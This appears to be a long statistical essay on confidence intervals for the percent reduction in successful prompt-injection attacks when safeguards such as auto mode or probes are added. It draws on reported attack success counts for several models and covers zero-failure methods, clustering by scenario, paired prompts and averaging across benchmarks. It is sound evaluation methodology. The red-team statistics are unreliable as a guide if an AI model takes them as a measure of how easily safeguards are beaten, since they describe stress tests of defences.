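For Sonnet 5, x is 12 and u is 0.265, so the risk ratio is at most 0.36 and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 64% to 100%. This calculation treats the 1,290 attempts as independent, but the 12 successes came from only 9 of the 129 environments, so the true lower limit is probably somewhat below 64%.

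Solving the same formula for x gives the number of baseline failures that an evaluator needs, with none in the treated condition, to support a given claim:

| Reduction of more than | Baseline failures needed, two-sided 95% interval | Baseline failures needed, one-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 39 | 32 |
| 99% | 371 | 302 |

The one-sided limit puts the whole 5% error on the lower end of the reduction, which replaces 40 with 20 in the formula. Möller and Ahrenfeldt prefer one-sided intervals in this situation because the other end of the interval is already at 100%. For Sonnet 5, the one-sided limit is 72% instead of 64%. An evaluator has to choose in advance, because switching from a planned two-sided interval when the treated count turns out to be zero raises the error rate as well as the limit.

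An estimated reduction of 100% can be weaker evidence than a smaller one. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, auto mode cut the number of successful attacks from about 406 to 1, an estimated reduction of 99.8% with an exact lower limit of 98.6%. Sonnet 5 has a higher estimated reduction, 100%, but its lower limit is much lower because it had so few baseline failures. Of the five configurations in which no attacks succeeded under auto mode, only Mythos 5 had enough baseline failures, about 383, to support a claim that the reduction is more than 99%.

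With n₀ baseline trials and n₁ treated trials, the limit becomes

R ≤ (n₀/n₁) × (40^(1/x) − 1)

Extra treated trials therefore raise the lower limit substantially if they produce no failures. If Anthropic had run 2,580 attempts with auto mode and still seen no successes, the lower limit for Sonnet 5 would be 82%. If it had instead doubled the baseline attempts and found 24 successes, the limit would rise only to 67%.

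The score method gives a simpler limit, R ≤ 3.84/x. For Sonnet 5 this is a reduction of at least 68%, close to the exact result, but the score interval excludes a reduction of zero with only four baseline failures. If a safeguard did nothing, four failures would all fall in the baseline 1 time in 16, or 6.3% of the time, which is above the intended 2.5%. The method's average error rate is lower because many evaluations have too few failures for the interval to exclude zero. If two failures are expected in each condition, the interval wrongly indicates a reduction about 2.1% of the time.

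The score method was also cautious on average in simulations from climate science. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2017) compared ten interval methods for the ratio of an extreme event's probability with and without human emissions, using 5,000 simulated datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, event probability and true ratio. With 100 climate-model runs per condition, the score method's limit on the smallest plausible effect was usually more cautious than necessary, but its limit on the largest plausible effect was sometimes not cautious enough. A developer who has four baseline failures and no treated failures should still use the exact limit, because the 6.3% applies to their particular evaluation.

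### No failures in the baseline

If the baseline has no failures and the treated condition has y, the same argument runs in reverse and gives a lower limit for the risk ratio:

R ≥ 1 / (40^(1/y) − 1)

When the baseline has no failures, the interval has no upper limit on how much the failure rate could have increased. One treated failure rules out only reductions above 97.4%. With six treated failures, the evaluator can conclude that the failure rate increased by at least 18%.

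Möller and Ahrenfeldt suggest swapping the groups in such cases and reporting the inverse ratio. Twelve failures with a safeguard and none without it would then be reported as a reduction of at least 64% from removing the safeguard. This is equivalent to a percent reduction of "−178% or worse" but easier to read.

Paciorek and colleagues often face this problem because a simulated climate without human emissions may never produce the extreme event. When they compared methods by simulation, the delta method and the bootstrap frequently gave no confidence limit. The score method and Wang and Shan's exact method always gave one unless neither condition had any events.

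### No failures in either condition

When neither condition has a failure, the evaluation still limits each failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When n attempts produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. For 1,290 attempts, it gives a bound of 0.23%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.69/n, or 0.29% for the same number of attempts. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a language-model study, reports both bounds for 998 trials without a success, 0.300% and 0.369%.

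Drug regulators require this calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The limit covers only failures that the evaluation could have detected. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

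The 3/n rule also applies to only one rate at a time. Five of the seven configurations that Anthropic tested with auto mode had no successes, and a claim about all five needs a higher limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple one, which replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories. Here M must be seven rather than five, because nobody knew beforehand which configurations would have no successes. The limit therefore rises from 0.23% to 0.38%.

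Anthropic writes that Opus 5's result with auto mode matches those of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and all three failure counts are zero. The true failure rates could still differ by any factor, so a valid interval for the percent reduction has to include every value up to 100%.

The absolute reduction is still bounded. If each rate is below 0.29%, they differ by at most 0.29 percentage points in either direction, with at least 95% confidence. Chao and colleagues list reporting only the absolute difference among the current recommendations for studies with zero events.

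### Adding a constant to each count

A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant c, usually 0.5, to the failures and to the non-failures in each condition. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives the resulting rate as (x + c)/(n + 2c), which then goes into the ordinary log method. For Sonnet 5, the result depends heavily on the constant:

| Constant added | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
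|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.2% | −317% to 99.998% |
| 0.25 | 98.0% | −7% to 99.96% |
| 0.5 | 96.0% | 33% to 99.8% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 41% to 99.0% |

The data are the same in every row, but the interval includes zero when the added constant is 0.25 and excludes it when the constant is 0.5. The variance of the log ratio includes 1/c for the treated condition, so a smaller constant widens the interval even as it moves the estimate closer to 100%. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis* gives an example with one treated failure and no baseline failures, where adding 0.5 to both counts changes the ratio from infinity to 1.5/0.5, or 3. Adding 0.1 would make it 11.

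Unequal samples create a worse problem, because the correction alone can produce a large apparent reduction. Suppose an evaluator runs 129 baseline trials and 1,290 treated trials and sees no failures in either. Adding 0.5 to the failure and non-failure counts in each condition gives failure rates of 0.5/130 and 0.5/1,291, a 90% reduction that comes entirely from the difference in sample sizes. With equal samples, the same correction gives a ratio of exactly 1 and an interval from about 1/50 to 50. The coverage of finite intervals like this can fall to about 1%.

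Sweeting and colleagues proposed making the constant proportional to each condition's number of trials, so that two conditions without failures always give a ratio of 1. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* prefers this to adding 0.5, especially when sample sizes differ. The choice can change a conclusion, as in a set of heparin trials discussed in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, where the interval for the pooled risk ratio included 1 under the proportional correction.

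Proportional constants do not solve the problem when only one condition has no failures. Suppose 12 of 1,290 baseline trials fail and none of 129 treated trials do. Adding 0.5 gives a reduction of 60%, and adding proportional constants gives 93%. Neither estimate is very reliable with so few treated trials, because the exact upper limit for the risk ratio is 3.6, meaning the failure rate could have more than tripled.

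### Priors on the failure rates

A Bayesian analysis needs no correction because its prior already allows for unobserved failures, but the result then depends heavily on the prior. For Sonnet 5, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the reduction is 67% with the uniform prior and 77% with the Jeffreys prior. It is about 91% with Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts still more weight on rates near zero. Smaller prior parameters therefore make the safeguard look more effective, whereas a smaller constant in the log method widens the interval.

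Some priors give a positive probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses one to model individual prompts that can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. For a whole safeguard, such a prior largely determines the conclusion before any data are collected. Suppose an evaluator gives auto mode a 50% chance of being perfect and otherwise uses the uniform prior. After 1,290 attempts without a success, the probability that it is perfect rises to 99.9%. Möller and Ahrenfeldt rejected priors of this kind because the probability placed on zero is subjective and strongly affects the interval.

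If neither condition has a failure, the interval for the ratio depends only on the priors and the sample sizes. With equal sample sizes, it runs from about 1/39 to 39 under the uniform prior and from about 1/650 to 650 under the Jeffreys prior. With 129 baseline trials and 1,290 treated trials, both priors give a median reduction of about 90%, an artifact that adding 0.5 also produces.

### How far the methods disagree

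Möller and Ahrenfeldt compared these approaches on six invented trials in which the treated group had no events. The one closest to an AI safety evaluation has 10,000 people in each group and 10 events in the control group. The table gives the upper limit of each two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio and the reduction it implies.

| Method | Highest risk ratio | Smallest reduction |
|---|---|---|
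| Count one treated non-event as an event, then use the log method | 0.78 | 22% |
| Add 1 to each count, then use the log method | 0.70 | 30% |
| Uniform prior on each rate | 0.39 | 61% |
| Cornfield's approximate interval for the odds ratio | 0.38 | 62% |
| Bayesian regression | 0.004 | 99.6% |

The exact conditional limit for the same counts is 55%. Bayesian regression is the outlier because it puts a prior on the logarithm of the ratio. An estimated ratio of zero corresponds to minus infinity on that scale, so the data pull the result toward zero without limit. Möller and Ahrenfeldt advise caution with this method and prefer priors on the two rates.

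The paper's result for the Jeffreys prior in this trial, a ratio of up to 0.37, looks like a mistake. A direct calculation gives 0.28, which is consistent with the paper's result of 0.26 for 10 events among 100 people. The uniform prior gives a value much closer to 0.37.

The comparison supports the view that precision depends on the number of failures rather than the sample size. In the trial with 100 people per group and the same 10 events, adding 1 gives an upper limit of 0.69 and Cornfield's method gives 0.35, and both limits are almost the same as with 10,000 per group. In the smallest trial, with two events in the control group and none in the treated group, every method except Bayesian regression gave an interval that included an increase in the event rate.

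These worked examples show how much the methods differ, but not which has the right coverage. Möller and Ahrenfeldt considered a formal check of coverage infeasible because an estimate of zero lies at the edge of the possible values. Paciorek and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the true rates above zero and simulating whole datasets, some of which happened to have no events.

The bootstrap fails differently because every resample of 1,290 attempts with no successes also has no successes, so the interval for the rate runs from zero to zero. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* warns that this does not establish zero risk. If neither condition has a failure, every resampled ratio is 0/0.

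*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling a single rate. Doing this in both of Sonnet 5's conditions gives a lower limit of about 67% for the reduction, which is close to the exact limit but again depends on an added constant.

### The evidence in a clean result

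Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result without failures should change someone's mind. The July preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research unit. In one example, a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or half that, 0.05%, and it has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. The likelihood ratio, the probability of this result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one, is

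(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Seeing no failures would only lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44% for someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

That conclusion depends on the pair of rates. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, or about 14 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. Even one failure in 520 prompts would favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% predicts about five. Kaur makes the same point in defense of benchmarks, arguing that they can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

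Kaur's calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. With Kaur's example of ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.87. If prompts from the same template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 52 independent trials and the ratio would be 0.97. Kaur cautions that substituting a smaller sample size is only an approximation, but correlation between prompts clearly moves the ratio toward 1.

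The assumption that every prompt has the same failure rate matters less. If the evaluator draws prompts independently and runs each one once, the chance of seeing no failures is the same whether every prompt fails 0.1% of the time or one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. The chances differ when prompts are run repeatedly. With 52 prompts run ten times each, the chance of seeing no failures is 59% in the first case and 95% in the second.

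A stronger attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is 9-to-1 evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure would provide in the example with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Developers would have to measure the actual success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends.

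The most important assumption for a percent reduction is that the baseline rate is known. Kaur's two rates could represent a safeguard that does nothing and one that halves failures, but only if the evaluator already knows that the baseline rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a baseline test of 520 prompts would have no failures 59% of the time, leaving the evaluator with no failures in either test and no information about the ratio.

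The Sonnet 5 results show how much this matters even with 12 baseline failures. If the true baseline rate were known to be 0.93%, seeing no failures in 1,290 attempts with auto mode would favor a halving of the failure rate over no effect by about 420 to 1. If we don't assume a baseline rate and use only the fact that all 12 failures occurred without auto mode, the ratio is about 32 to 1.

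## Repeated attempts, shared prompts and averages over benchmarks

The intervals calculated so far for Opus 5's drop from 15 successful attacks to 7 treat every attempt as independent. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and in every Opus 5 configuration all the successes came from one scenario. An attack that works once in a scenario will probably work there again, so the 15 successes may be one discovery repeated 15 times.

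How much this matters depends on what the percent reduction is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If we care only about these 14 scenarios, extra attempts in them add information, and an interval of −14% to 81% is about right. Most readers want to know how much the probes would help in other scenarios of the same kind, and for that the sample size is closer to 14 than to 2,800. The attacker succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios, so an exact 95% interval for the share of such scenarios it can break runs from 0.2% to 34%.

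### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator makes m attempts in each scenario, and any two attempts in the same scenario have correlation ρ. Each attempt has variance v = p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts adds a covariance of ρv. The number of failures in a scenario then has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 2,800 attempts are equivalent to about 134 independent ones. Dividing the 15 baseline failures by the same factor leaves 0.7 of a failure.

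The correlation in the Opus 5 results appears to be about that size. If every attempt within a scenario has the same failure probability, ρ is the variance of the scenarios' failure rates divided by p(1 − p). With a rate of 7.5% in one scenario and zero in the other 13, ρ is about 0.07 and the design effect is 15, which equals the number of failures, as it does whenever all the failures fall in one scenario. The standard error of the count is then as large as the count itself, so the relative standard error is 100%, the same as for a single independent failure, compared with 26% from the simple formula.

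Other evaluations have very different correlations. Qiu measured 0.74 for math problems generated from a shared template, but a median of 0.034 for software tasks from the same code repository. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses 15 tasks with five repetitions each. Intervals computed by resampling its tasks are typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treat attempts as independent, which implies a design effect of about 2.3 and a correlation of about 0.3.

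*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this reasoning to language-model evaluations, and later guidance mostly extends or disputes that paper. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between questions in the same group by adding the products of their scores' deviations from the mean, for every pair, to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they came from separate questions.

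Developers don't have to follow such advice. Even NIST's draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. Anthropic's prompt injection tables list the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded beside each attack success rate. Readers can therefore see how successes cluster by scenario, but the tables don't include standard errors.

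### More scenarios or more attempts

If a model attempts each of k scenarios m times, and outcomes within a scenario have correlation ρ, the km attempts are equivalent to km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent attempts. As m grows, this number approaches k/ρ. With 14 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the attempts are equivalent to fewer than 140 independent ones, however many times the model repeats each scenario.

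| Scenarios | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 200 | 2,800 | 134 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 28,000 | 139 |
| 140 | 20 | 2,800 | 966 |
| 280 | 10 | 2,800 | 1,474 |
| 2,800 | 1 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

Ten times as many attempts in the same scenarios would add almost no information, but spreading the original 2,800 attempts over 140 scenarios would give about seven times as much. Miller reaches a similar conclusion about repeated answers. If question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

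Repeated attempts are still useful in a security test. An adaptive attacker needs them to find a weakness, and a scenario that fails once in 100 attempts will usually produce no failures in ten. Realistic scenarios also take effort to build, which is a reason to reuse them. But once an evaluator has found a weakness, exploiting it another 100 times reveals little about other scenarios.

### Resampling whole scenarios

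A scenario-level bootstrap allows for clustering without an estimate of ρ. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing model evaluations, provides a bootstrap of this kind for single scores. For a percent reduction, it works as follows:

1. Draw 14 scenarios at random from the 14, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every attempt from each drawn scenario, in both conditions.
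3. Calculate the percent reduction from the combined counts.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Anthropic does not say whether the attacker succeeded in the same scenario with and without the probes. If it did, a resample that includes this scenario c times has 15c baseline failures and 7c treated failures, so the reduction is 1 − 7c/15c, or 53.3%, for any c above zero. The chance that a resample leaves the scenario out is (13/14)¹⁴, or 35%, and the ratio is then 0/0. If the software discards those resamples, the 95% interval runs from 53.3% to 53.3%.

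If the attacker instead succeeded in one scenario under the baseline and a different one under the treated condition, about 12% of resamples contain neither scenario and give 0/0. About 24% contain only the baseline's scenario and give a 100% reduction. Another 24% contain only the treated condition's scenario and give an infinite increase, so the interval has no lower limit. The published table would be the same in both cases.

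An interval of zero width is more misleading than an unbounded one. Readers can tell from an unbounded interval that the evaluation has not settled the question, but an interval from 53.3% to 53.3% would lead them to conclude that Anthropic had measured the probes' effect on Opus 5 perfectly. They would then trust that result more than the one for Opus 4.8, which rests on hundreds of failures in several scenarios. The width is zero because the bootstrap estimates variation between scenarios from differences among those in the sample, and when one scenario has all the failures, no other scenario has a reduction to compare with its own.

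The zero-width interval also leaves out the random variation between attempts within the scenario. That scenario had 15 successes in 200 attempts without the probes and 7 in 200 with them, so the log method gives an interval of −12% to 81% for the reduction in that scenario alone. Resampling the attempts within each drawn scenario accounts for this variation, but not for the variation between scenarios.

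Qiu found that bootstrap intervals can have low coverage when there are few groups. For an average score on 100 math problems from ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates had 51% coverage, and a bootstrap that resampled templates had 85%. For 40 software tasks from two repositories, a bootstrap that resampled repositories had 53% coverage. With one repository, every resample was identical, so coverage was zero.

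### Clustered variance for the log ratio

Miller's clustered formulas are for average scores and differences between them, but the delta method extends them to the logarithm of the risk ratio. Let x₀ᵢ and x₁ᵢ be the baseline and treated failures in scenario i, with the same number of attempts in every scenario and condition. Then

variance of ln(risk ratio) ≈ [k / (k − 1)] × Σ(x₁ᵢ/x₁ − x₀ᵢ/x₀)²

Each term compares a scenario's share of the treated failures with its share of the baseline failures. A scenario that is hard in both conditions has similar shares and adds little to the variance. The variance comes from scenarios where the safeguard works unusually well or badly, along with ordinary noise.

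An invented example with 20 scenarios and 50 attempts per condition in each shows the effect. Only six scenarios have any failures:

| Scenario | Baseline failures | Treated failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

The estimated reduction is 60%. Its interval depends on how the evaluator handles the scenarios:

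| Assumption | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 0.30 | 29% to 78% |
| Attempts are clustered, and each condition has its own scenarios | 0.66 | −46% to 89% |
| Attempts are clustered, and both conditions share the same scenarios | 0.30 | 28% to 78% |

Clustering makes each failure rate much less certain, but most of that uncertainty cancels in the ratio because the same scenarios are hard in both conditions. Applying a design effect of 20.9 to a comparison on shared scenarios can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty. Less of the uncertainty cancels when the safeguard's effect differs a lot between scenarios.

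The formula doesn't give a useful interval for the Opus 5 comparison either. If the attacker succeeded in the same scenario both times, that scenario's share is 1 in each condition, so the variance is zero and the interval is falsely precise, as it was with the bootstrap. If the attacker succeeded in two different scenarios, the standard error is 1.47 and the interval runs from −728% to 97%.

Even with several informative scenarios, the normal approximation may be poor. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that Miller's clustered standard errors fail in small evaluations, based on simulations with grouped questions. It favors a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

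### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the variation between scenarios together with the safeguard's effect. For rare failures, one version is

ln(pᵢ) = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ) × t

where t is 0 in the baseline condition and 1 in the treated condition. The scenario's difficulty is uᵢ, and vᵢ is the amount by which the safeguard's effect in that scenario differs from its typical effect b. The risk ratio in a typical scenario is eᵇ. Both uᵢ and vᵢ vary from one scenario to the next, and the model estimates their standard deviations from the data.

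The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a framework for fitting Bayesian models with this kind of structure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication that NIST announced, recommends a related class, generalized linear mixed models. It reports fitting these to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for accuracy on the wider population of questions were narrower than those from simple averages, but the method requires more assumptions about how questions vary.

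These statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating a table question would therefore add less information than repeating a logic question.

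With one informative scenario, the data provide almost no information about τ, the standard deviation of vᵢ, so its value has to come from an assumption or outside data. The variance of the log ratio for Opus 5 is 0.209 from noise alone, and τ² adds to it. If τ is 0.5, most scenarios have a risk ratio within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one, and the interval for the typical reduction is −76% to 88%. If τ is 1, the interval is −303% to 95%.

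An older model could supply a better value. In the same computer-use test with thinking, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7 of the 14 scenarios without probes and in 8 with probes. Anthropic could use those scenarios to estimate how much the probes' effect varies, though it might vary differently for Opus 5. Qiu shows that estimating variation from earlier systems can work for single scores. Data from ten earlier submissions to a software benchmark predicted how much a new submission's score would vary when its tasks came from only a few repositories. The predictions were usually within 3% for a typical submission.

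### The same prompts in both conditions

When an evaluator runs each prompt once in both conditions, every prompt has one of four outcomes:

| | Treated condition fails | Treated condition does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline fails | a | b |
| Baseline does not fail | c | d |

The b and c prompts are discordant, meaning that only one condition failed on each. If the safeguard has no effect, a discordant prompt is equally likely to be b or c. McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the split between b and c is more uneven than chance would explain. Chandrahas uses exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant prompts and an approximation otherwise.

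Counting discordant scenarios normally requires prompt-level results, but the browser-use test doesn't need them for configurations that had no successful attacks with auto mode. Attacks on Sonnet 5 with thinking succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so all nine must be discordant in the same direction. If auto mode had no effect, the probability of a split this one-sided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%. For Opus 5 with thinking, the split is 11 to 0 and the probability is 0.1%.

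Counting scenarios also avoids assuming that the ten attempts in each one are independent. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the exact method gives a reduction of at least 49% in the share of scenarios where Sonnet 5 fails at least once, compared with at least 64% for individual attempts.

McNemar's test asks only whether there is an effect. For an interval around the percent reduction, start with the variance of the log ratio for independent conditions, 1/x₁ + 1/x₀, where x₁ = a + c and x₀ = b + a. Shared failures make the two counts move together, with a covariance of about a, which subtracts 2a/(x₁x₀). The result simplifies to

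variance of ln(risk ratio) ≈ (b + c) / [(a + b)(a + c)]

Prompts that fail in both conditions appear only in the denominator. Suppose 15 of 2,800 different prompts fail at baseline and 7 fail with the safeguard:

| Prompts that fail in both conditions | Discordant prompts, b and c | 95% interval for the reduction | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 and 7 | −14% to 81% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 11 and 3 | 5% to 77% | 0.06 |
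| 7 | 8 and 0 | 20% to 73% | 0.008 |

Pairing narrows the interval only if the same prompts tend to fail in both conditions. If every prompt had the same small chance of failing, the expected overlap would be 0.04 prompts, and pairing would not narrow the interval. Pairing helps most when a few prompts are vulnerable and the rest almost never fail. In the middle row, the interval excludes zero, but the exact test's p-value is just above 0.05. They disagree because the interval relies on a normal approximation.

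Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical. Under Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of their difference, although the paper's worked example gives a reduction of one third. Miller and Chandrahas both give intervals for the difference between two scores, which corresponds to the absolute reduction. Dividing such an interval by the observed baseline rate does not give a valid interval for the percent reduction, because it ignores the uncertainty in the baseline.

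Outside readers often cannot pair models' results. Chandrahas compared nine models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions but had to treat their results as unpaired because only overall accuracies were public. When the attacker is adaptive, even the developer can pair only the scenarios, because the 37th attempt against one system may have nothing in common with the 37th attempt against another.

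### Reductions that change with persistence

Allowing more attempts shrinks the percent reduction when every prompt has the same failure probability. If the probability varies between prompts, the effect depends on how the safeguard changes that variation. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success per attempt on 10 of 100 prompts and no chance on the other 90. One safeguard halves the chance on all 10 vulnerable prompts. Another reduces it to zero on five of them and leaves the other five unchanged.

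| Attempts allowed per prompt | Prompts broken at baseline, of 100 | Reduction if the chance halves on all ten | Reduction if five prompts become safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 7.9 | 32% | 50% |
| 50 | 9.9 | 7% | 50% |
| 200 | 10.0 | less than 0.01% | 50% |

A single-attempt test cannot distinguish these two safeguards, even though the first is nearly useless against a persistent attacker and the second still halves the number of broken prompts.

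Anthropic's coding test looks like a mixture of the two. With thinking on, the probes cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but they cut the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts by only 35%, from 23 to 15. With thinking off, the same two reductions were 76% and 32%. Much of the benefit came from attacks succeeding less often in scenarios that stayed vulnerable. For Opus 5 with thinking, both reductions were 69%, which is closer to the second safeguard, though only 13 scenarios had a success without the probes.

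*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses a Beta(α, β) distribution to model how the probability of a successful attack varies between prompts. Under this model, the share of prompts with no success after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. A small α means that many prompts have a success probability near zero, so additional attempts raise the overall success rate slowly. In the paper's example of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with the lower success rate at one attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts.

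Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a success probability of exactly zero. If the distribution describes both conditions, repeated attempts eventually succeed on every prompt in both, and the percent reduction approaches zero as the number of attempts N grows. The reduction can last only if the safeguard makes some prompts impossible to break, which no finite number of attempts can prove.

An interval method that works for one attempt per question may also fail for repeated attempts. Qiu multiplied the width of ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated on other questions. For single-attempt scores on math problems from a few templates, the widened intervals had coverage of 93% to 98%. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

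### Averages over benchmarks

A developer may want to publish one overall reduction across several benchmarks. Suppose a safeguard lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20% on one benchmark and raises it from 0.2% to 0.4% on another. The reductions are 50% and −100%, and their mean is −25%. With 1,000 trials per condition on each benchmark, however, total failures fall from 402 to 204, a 49% reduction.

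The table shows the results of five ways of combining the benchmarks, both for this example and for the probes' effect on Opus 5 without thinking. Anthropic's published rates imply that successful attacks on Opus 5 fell from 33 to 14 in coding and rose from 11 to 12 in computer use. The intervals assume independent trials.

| Method | Invented example | 95% interval | Opus 5, coding and computer use |
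|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the percent reductions | −25% | −195% to 145% | 24% |
| Pooled failures | 49% | 41% to 56% | 41% |
| Mantel-Haenszel | 49% | 41% to 56% | 41% |
| Inverse-variance weighting of log ratios | 49% | 42% to 56% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of the risk ratios | 0% | −134% to 57% | 32% |

The mean of the percent reductions depends heavily on the second benchmark, which has only two baseline failures. If the safeguard had produced one failure there instead of four, every method in the table would give 50%. This change of three responses out of 4,000 would move the mean by 75 percentage points and the pooled reduction by less than one point.

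Pooling adds the failures from all benchmarks before calculating the reduction. It measures how many fewer failures occurred on this mix of prompts, but it requires the same mix in both conditions. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, and the evaluator runs 1,000 baseline trials on each benchmark but 500 treated trials on the harder one and 1,500 on the easier one. The expected failures are 402 at baseline and 203 with the safeguard, a pooled reduction of about 50% that comes entirely from the change in the mix.

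The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this error by comparing the conditions within each benchmark before combining them:

risk ratio = Σ(x₁ᵢ × n₀ᵢ/Nᵢ) / Σ(x₀ᵢ × n₁ᵢ/Nᵢ)

Here i stands for a benchmark and Nᵢ is its total number of trials across both conditions. In the example with the changed mix, the formula gives a ratio of exactly 1. When the two conditions have equal numbers of trials on every benchmark, it gives the same answer as pooling. It also works without an added constant when one benchmark has a zero count.

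Inverse-variance weighting averages the log ratios, giving each a weight of 1 divided by its variance. The log ratio has a variance of 0.0055 on the first benchmark and 0.748 on the second, so the first gets 99% of the weight. This weighting gives the most precise estimate if the true ratio is the same on both benchmarks, but it can't include a benchmark with no failures in one condition, because the log ratio is undefined there.

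The geometric mean of the risk ratios gives every benchmark equal weight, and a halving and a doubling cancel out, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1. This removes the asymmetry that pulls the mean percent reduction below zero. The result is still imprecise because half the weight goes to a ratio of four failures to two.

Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the reductions themselves, expressed as headroom closed. For reductions of 50% and 90%, their score is 67%, while the geometric mean of the risk ratios gives a reduction of 78%. Their score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement over its baseline, which discourages the AI researchers from fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. The score would be a poor estimate for benchmarks with rare failures. In the invented example, going from one treated failure to two on the second benchmark would lower it from 50% to zero.

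None of the methods in the table weights benchmarks by how often users send each kind of prompt. If prompts like those in the first benchmark made up 0.1% of real traffic and prompts like those in the second made up the rest, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.24% to 0.42%, an increase of 75%. That estimate would depend mostly on the second benchmark, where failures rose from two to four, so its confidence interval would be very wide.

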